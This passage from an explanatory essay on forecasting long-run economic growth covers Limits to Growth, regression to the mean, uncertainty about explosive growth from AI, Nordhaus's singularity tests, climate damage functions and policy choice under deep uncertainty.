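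Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in *The Debate on World Dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had taken a single relationship from the model, with everything else held fixed, and compared it with real data in which several influences change together. This is a fair criticism of the population evidence, but it does little to answer the broader objection that the result depends on assumptions about technology for which Forrester had no data. Nordhaus had no data on technical progress in the twenty-first century either. His changes to the model showed that collapse was not inevitable, but they did not show that growth would continue.

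Meadows and colleagues said their simulations indicated how the system tends to behave and were not exact predictions. Critics often treat one table in the report as a failed forecast because it shows oil reserves lasting 31 years at constant use and 20 at growing use. But the same table shows that five times as much oil would last 50 years at growing use, and the simulations did not assume that the smaller reserve estimate was right.

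Later researchers have compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner, in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run better than runs with much better technology or deliberate stabilisation. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) found that later data most closely matched two other runs. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a much milder decline.

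These comparisons are evidence against the common belief that events have refuted the report. But they can't confirm the collapse, because the runs differ little before about 2020. Similarly, von Foerster's equation matched population well up to 1990, and that match was also compatible with very different futures.

In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2024), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. The adjusted model still projects a collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

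### How well past growth predicts later growth

Comparing many countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next provides a better basis for general conclusions than individual stories do. William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers made this comparison in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993) and found correlations between decades of only 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, differences in past growth account for just 9% of the variation in later growth.

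In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers questioned forecasts that China and India would keep growing at their recent pace. They found that unusually fast growth rarely lasts, and that forecasters extrapolate it anyway. Spells in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year had a median length of nine years and often ended in a sudden drop. China's spell had already lasted more than three decades, longer than any other in the data.

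The size of the correction is easy to calculate. If the spread of growth rates across countries is about the same in both periods, then

expected later growth = average + correlation × (past growth − average)

For a country that has been growing at 8% when the average is 2%, a correlation of 0.3 implies expected future growth of 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8%. At that rate, its economy would be 2.1 times as large after twenty years, compared with 4.7 times if growth stayed at 8%.

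China's record since 2014 partly supports the warning. Official figures show growth falling to about 5% in 2024, well below its earlier pace but still above the world average. Pritchett and Summers had said that forecasters should consider a much wider range of outcomes, not that a sharp slowdown was inevitable.

This is good evidence against projecting a recent burst of growth, such as a few strong years of investment in AI, several decades ahead. It is less useful for judging whether the world average will change, because the sample covers only the industrial era and the rule predicts that each country's growth will move towards that era's average. The same rule, applied to Britain in 1800 with data from earlier centuries, would have predicted that growth would fall back to almost zero.

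### What economists expect by 2100

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus estimated how uncertain growth is over the whole century. They surveyed economists, who gave a range of growth rates with probabilities attached, and compared the answers with ranges from Müller and Watson's method for slow-moving data. Their main estimate is that world output per person will grow at a median rate of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

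That spread is considerably wider than earlier forecasts implied, and compounding magnifies it. Average growth of 1% a year would make people about 2.4 times as rich by 2100, compared with 6.5 times at 2.1% and 17 times at 3.2%.

World output per person has grown by roughly 1.5% to 2% a year since 2010, depending on how statisticians weight poorer countries. This is a little below the forecast's median and well inside its range, but it is a weak test of the forecast. If growth averaged 1.75% for the first 15 years, it would need to average 2.17% over the other 75 to match the median.

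The range implies that explosive growth is very unlikely. If output per person grew at 2% until 2090 and at 30% for the last ten years of the century, the average over the 90 years would be 4.8%, about 2.4 standard deviations above the median. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance of an average that high is below 1%, and an earlier explosion would be even less likely. Davidson's estimate of about 30% for explosive growth this century is therefore far higher than this forecast implies. The first fifteen years can't show which forecast is right, because both allow for ordinary growth in that period.

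Müller, James Stock and Watson pooled records for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022). This gave narrower intervals than modeling each country alone, but the 100-year forecasts were still very uncertain.

### Which forecasts people remember

A 75-year forecast can be scored today only if it was made by 1951. Most forecasts of explosive growth from AI are less than twenty years old and concern the middle or end of this century, so almost none can be scored yet. The few older forecasts that people still discuss are not a random sample.

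Von Foerster's article became famous because it named a day and predicted something absurd, and it inspired newspaper stories and a series of comic strips. Far fewer people remember the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people in 2000. That was within about 2% of the outcome, while von Foerster's equation was 14% too high. A list of famous forecasts will therefore make long-range forecasting look worse than it is. Selection can also make it look better, when an organisation or a school of thought repeats its successes and omits the rest.

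The remedy is to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz did this for population, comparing 1,000 forecasts with the later figures. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) writes that the comparisons left "ample room for improvement". This method suits population because forecasts are numbers that can be checked against a later census. Keyfitz observes that it is hard to establish what Marx or Weber forecast, and harder to decide what happened. Nobody has a comparable collection of long-range growth forecasts.

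Von Foerster's equation, Kremer's regression extended from 1960 and Hanson's accelerating curve all projected infinite values that have not occurred. But they use nearly the same law and much of the same history, so they may amount to one failure rather than three. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives the next such forecast a one in five chance of success after three independent failures, and a one in three chance after one.

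Counting successes also works poorly when the event of interest is rare. A forecaster who predicted every year from 1000 to 1800 that the next fifty years would bring no lasting rise in the growth rate would have been right more than nine times in ten, but would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

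## What the models can still be used for

A forecaster in 1750 could have avoided that failure by giving a lasting rise in growth some probability and watching for early signs of one, without predicting the Industrial Revolution itself. Models that can't reliably predict when growth will rise may still help with both tasks.

### Widening a forecast

Roodman doesn't propose replacing ordinary forecasts with his curve. He suggests mixing a little of it into them. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% weight to an accelerating model, which puts the chance of explosive growth by some date at 50%, and 95% weight to an ordinary model, which puts it at 0.1%. Her overall chance is

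0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 2.6%

This is 26 times the ordinary model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from a model she thinks is probably wrong. Her forecast now has a fatter tail, meaning more probability on extreme outcomes, but her median forecast barely changes.

Expected future output, by contrast, is infinite in Roodman's model, so the average of the mixture is also infinite, as he points out. It would still be infinite if she gave the model a weight of one in a billion. An average that doesn't depend on the weight can't guide a decision, so she has to cap output at a physically possible level or work with probabilities instead.

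Those probabilities depend almost entirely on the weight and are always close to half of it. A weight of 1% gives 0.6%, and a weight of 20% gives 10%. The calculation is therefore of little use to her until she can explain where the 5% came from.

Evidence can change a weight. If the slow growth of recent decades is four times as likely under the ordinary model as under the other (an invented figure), her 5% falls to 1.3%, and the overall chance falls to about 0.75%. But the growth record doesn't provide the starting weight. Someone might start at 50% if they see two rival laws of growth, or at 2% if they see one odd curve among dozens of respectable models. She should therefore show her result for a range of starting weights.

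Averaging also assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, and both may be wrong. In Davidson's account, growth stays ordinary until machines can replace workers and then accelerates, so the weight on each model should depend on how likely such machines are. This is a better way to set the weights because new evidence about such machines appears every year, but hardly any appears about which curve fits all of history.

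### When the argument itself may be wrong

Another way to find the weight is to ask how likely it is that the ordinary forecast rests on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, develop this idea for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

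An expert report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is right. Suppose the reported figure is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

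A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York state, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

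That analysis did contain a flaw. It counted the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the danger is greater.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the background theory, in the model and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Roodman's curve could fail in each of these ways. The theory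 that output drives growth may be wrong, the model's single equation with one kind of shock may describe growth badly, or the code may contain a bug.

In Roodman's model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, the most extreme number in the growth literature. Under the formula, even a one in a million chance that the model is wrong would far outweigh that figure.

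Allowing for the chance that a forecast is unsound also counts against overconfident forecasts of steady growth. As an invented example, a forecast might put explosive growth at 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the forecast is unsound, and a 10% chance of explosive growth if it is, the overall chance is about 2.1%. The 20% is plausible. When Müller and Watson tested 90% intervals that assumed a fixed average for interest rates, the intervals contained the outcome only 24% of the time. The 10% is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues face the same problem with particle colliders, and admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were unsound.

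Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it. But when an estimate is extremely low, doubt raises it, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers extremely high estimates. Davidson's estimate of a 30% chance of explosive growth this century is not close to either extreme, so doubt has no predictable effect on it.

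Ord and colleagues say the argument doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though no proof that they are harmless can be perfectly certain. Dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, they argue, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Explosive growth does have a plausible mechanism, so its risks don't cancel in this way. A related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone can demand action by pairing a tiny probability with a huge enough stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for disasters from AI are far from tiny. That reply depends on the claimed probabilities having some basis, and whether a weight of 5% has one is in dispute.

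### Knowing what to watch

Economists can also use a growth model to work out what they should already be seeing if explosive growth were on its way. Nordhaus (2015) did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, a little below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

In his model, the quality of information capital, such as computers and software, improves by 10% a year while the number of workers stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and workers is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on information capital, and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*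 notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus also looks at consumers, where prices help reveal the elasticity. Suppose information goods get 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of spending on them to spending on other goods rises by

(1.25 − 1) × 10% = 2.5% a year

With an elasticity of 0.75, the cheaper good's share of spending falls by 2.5% a year. American spending on computers followed the opposite pattern, rising from about 2.0% of consumption in 2000 to about 2.6% a decade later. But across all consumer spending since 1929, goods that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share.

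| Sign of an approaching singularity | American record up to about 2014 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on fast-improving goods | Share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slight downward trend since 1949 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
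| Capital grows much faster than output | Slower than output | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Up, but still small | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Slowed after 2000 | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests until they reached 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share of income reaches that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital takes more than a century. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the version Nordhaus later published (2021) puts 20% growth at least a hundred years away.

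That date deserves less trust than the tests because it comes from fitting a line to a few decades of data and extending it for a century, which is what the critics object to. The tests describe the present. Nordhaus hoped they would let economists keep a "running scoreboard", which doesn't require knowing when an explosion would come.

Official statistics might miss an acceleration if they undercount the benefits of new technology. Nordhaus considers the information technology that consumers buy, about 2.5% of the economy, and supposes that statisticians understate its productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He calculates in his working paper that this would hide 0.025 points of overall growth a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, ten times as much. This is the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warn about. Correcting it doesn't support the case for an approaching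 singularity, because even 0.25 points could not hide growth anywhere near 20%.

### The scoreboard in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a scoreboard of this kind, with twelve indicators, every month. For each indicator, the researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate where it might have gone without a transformation, then compare the latest value with the simulations. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

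On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
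| Neutral | Growth in output, in overall productivity, in output per hour and in energy use; two measures of how much of the price of goods ends up with owners of capital |

Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve indicators above the 80% line. If the indicators were independent, six or more would get there only about 2% of the time. But they overlap, since two track software and a third tracks information equipment. The method also makes high ratings easier to reach for anything with a long upward trend, because the simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level and a trend that merely continues will eventually look unusual. The lab chose this rule so that persistent trends would count as evidence. Both strong ratings went to trends that began long before today's AI systems and have simply continued.

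Even the choice of indicators depends on theory. Nordhaus expected capital to grow much faster than output as a singularity approached. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped this test because each machine in a fully automated economy would probably produce ever more, so the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall. If the lab is right, one of Nordhaus's negative results was not evidence against a singularity. The lab's ratings can also change with little new evidence. An earlier version of its page rated real interest rates neutral and described them in exactly the same words that now accompany a mild rating.

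A sign can also appear for reasons other than new technology. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics observes that output in American information and communication industries rose while employment fell, and concludes that AI is contributing a lot to productivity. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a disruption. Across the economy, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. New technology could explain that, but growth in capital input also fell, which fits that explanation less well. One strong series is therefore weak evidence, while several rising together, including productivity, would be much harder to attribute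 to other causes.

### Putting assumptions on the table

Climate economists have also long debated whether a model with weak foundations is better than none. They use integrated assessment models to estimate how much harm an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. These models link emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic losses. The second link is called the damage function.

In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that these functions have no real basis in theory or data, and that the models therefore create an illusion of knowledge and precision. Forty years earlier, Nordhaus had made a similar complaint about Forrester, accusing him of measurement without data. Nordhaus later built the best known of the models that Pindyck criticized.

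Two damage functions show what worried Pindyck. In one used by Nordhaus, warming of T degrees Celsius reduces output by the fraction

1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²)

Martin Weitzman added one more term, (T/6.081)^6.754, inside the brackets. He chose it so that six degrees of warming would destroy half of output.

| Warming | Loss, Nordhaus | Loss, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
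| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The functions give nearly the same results at temperatures close to those already experienced, but differ more than sixfold at six degrees, where there is no data. Rival growth curves likewise give similar results for years close to the historical record and diverge for years far beyond it.

The models' defenders reply that a government regulating emissions has to weigh costs against benefits somehow, and that assumptions written in an equation are easier to challenge than unstated ones. The table supports them. If Nordhaus had not written his function down, Weitzman could not have changed one term, compared the results, and shown that the catastrophic cases mattered.

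Pindyck's side can reasonably reply that an official who reads that a tonne of carbon costs $40 sees the number but not the equation, and that a number from a large computer model sounds more reliable than a guess. A modeller can also choose the inputs that give a welcome result. Writing an assumption down helps only if the people who use the result can see how much it depends on that assumption. A growth modeller can meet much of this objection by reporting how the forecast changes under rival assumptions, as Roodman does with his data series, instead of publishing one date.

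Models can also be used to show that a popular argument doesn't work. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those reasons would count heavily against transformative AI this century. Davidson looked for such reasons and, according to Coefficient Giving, found none good enough to dismiss the possibility. This removes an objection that people might otherwise treat as decisive, but the result is modest because many things that economics can't rule out will never happen.

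### Asking experts instead

Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he surveyed economists and climate scientists about the chance of extreme losses and the emission cuts needed to avoid them. Their answers implied a cost of $200 or more per tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimate fell to between $80 and $100 when he dropped the outliers and kept only the most confident experts. His results therefore also depended heavily on his choice of which answers to include, but readers could see that choice.

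Surveys about AI need careful reading too. Suppose the median member of a panel gives a 70% chance that AI able to do any job a person can do remotely will arrive by 2100. If it does arrive by then, the panel's median date is 2060. (Both figures are invented.)

The even chance of arrival by 2060 applies only if the technology arrives this century, a condition that is easy to overlook. With a 70% chance of arrival this century, the chance of arrival by 2060 is only 35%. Davidson estimates a chance of about 60% that explosive growth would follow AI of this kind, so the chance that it arrives by 2060 and leads to explosive growth is about 21%. The 35% comes from the survey and growth theory informs the 60%, so a reader who rejects one estimate can replace it and keep the other.

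Experts can consider politics, company plans and recent experiments, which growth equations leave out. But they have seen no more economic transformations than the modellers have, and outsiders can't inspect how they reach their answers. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years. In the large survey they cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year.

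Experts may also be too cautious. Their forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks than they predict, but a weaker reason to bring forward every date in their forecasts, since the economy may respond slowly to better AI. Forecast errors can also change direction over time. Von Foerster's equation gave figures for world population that were too low for three decades and then far too high.

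### Choosing without a trusted forecast

A government may have to act before anyone settles these questions. Planners can test each policy in several futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, rather than finding the best policy for the most likely future. This approach is common when experts can't agree on probabilities, a situation known as deep uncertainty.

Suppose a government is considering an income-support scheme in case machines replace many workers. It can do nothing, build a large scheme now, or build a small one that it can expand quickly. The table gives invented costs for each option, in billions, including the harm to workers left unprotected.

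| Policy | Stagnation | Steady growth | Explosive growth with falling wages | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 5 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Large scheme now | 40 | 30 | 10 | 35 |
| Small, expandable scheme | 8 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

Regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best one for the future that occurs. If growth explodes, doing nothing costs 90 billion more than the large scheme. In every future, the small scheme costs at most 15 billion more than the best policy, so a planner who wants to minimise the largest regret would choose it without estimating how likely each future is.

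A weakness of this rule is that it gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one. If the actual chance of explosive growth is tiny, the small scheme wastes money. Anyone who can add a terrible enough scenario to the table can also control the decision, so the rule is still open to a form of Pascal's mugging.

Rough probabilities can still help in choosing a policy. If the only possibilities are steady and explosive growth, the small scheme has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of explosive growth is between about 6% and 62%. Forecasters who put that chance at 10% and at 50% can therefore support the same policy. Someone who accepts the earlier figure of 2.6% should prefer to do nothing, and the argument about where the 5% weight came from matters a great deal for them.

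Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar mix of preparation and delay, with agreed signals for when a government should reconsider. They also want forecasters to say how each available policy would change the outcome, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell what to do about it.

A plan to expand later works only if the signal comes early enough, and here a growth model can be useful again. World output has grown by as much as 7.5% in a single year since 1950, so a government that wanted to avoid false alarms might wait until growth reached 8%. In the equation g = s·y^B, 1/g falls by B each year, so growth takes

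(1/0.08 − 1/0.30)/B

years to climb from 8% to 30%. With Roodman's B of 0.55, that is about 17 years. If machines made the feedback four times as strong, it would be only about four. A scheme that took five years to expand would be ready in the first case and late in the second. To be safe in both, the government would have to act on earlier signals, such as the two that Sarma and colleagues suggest: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Acting that early would also mean accepting more false alarms.
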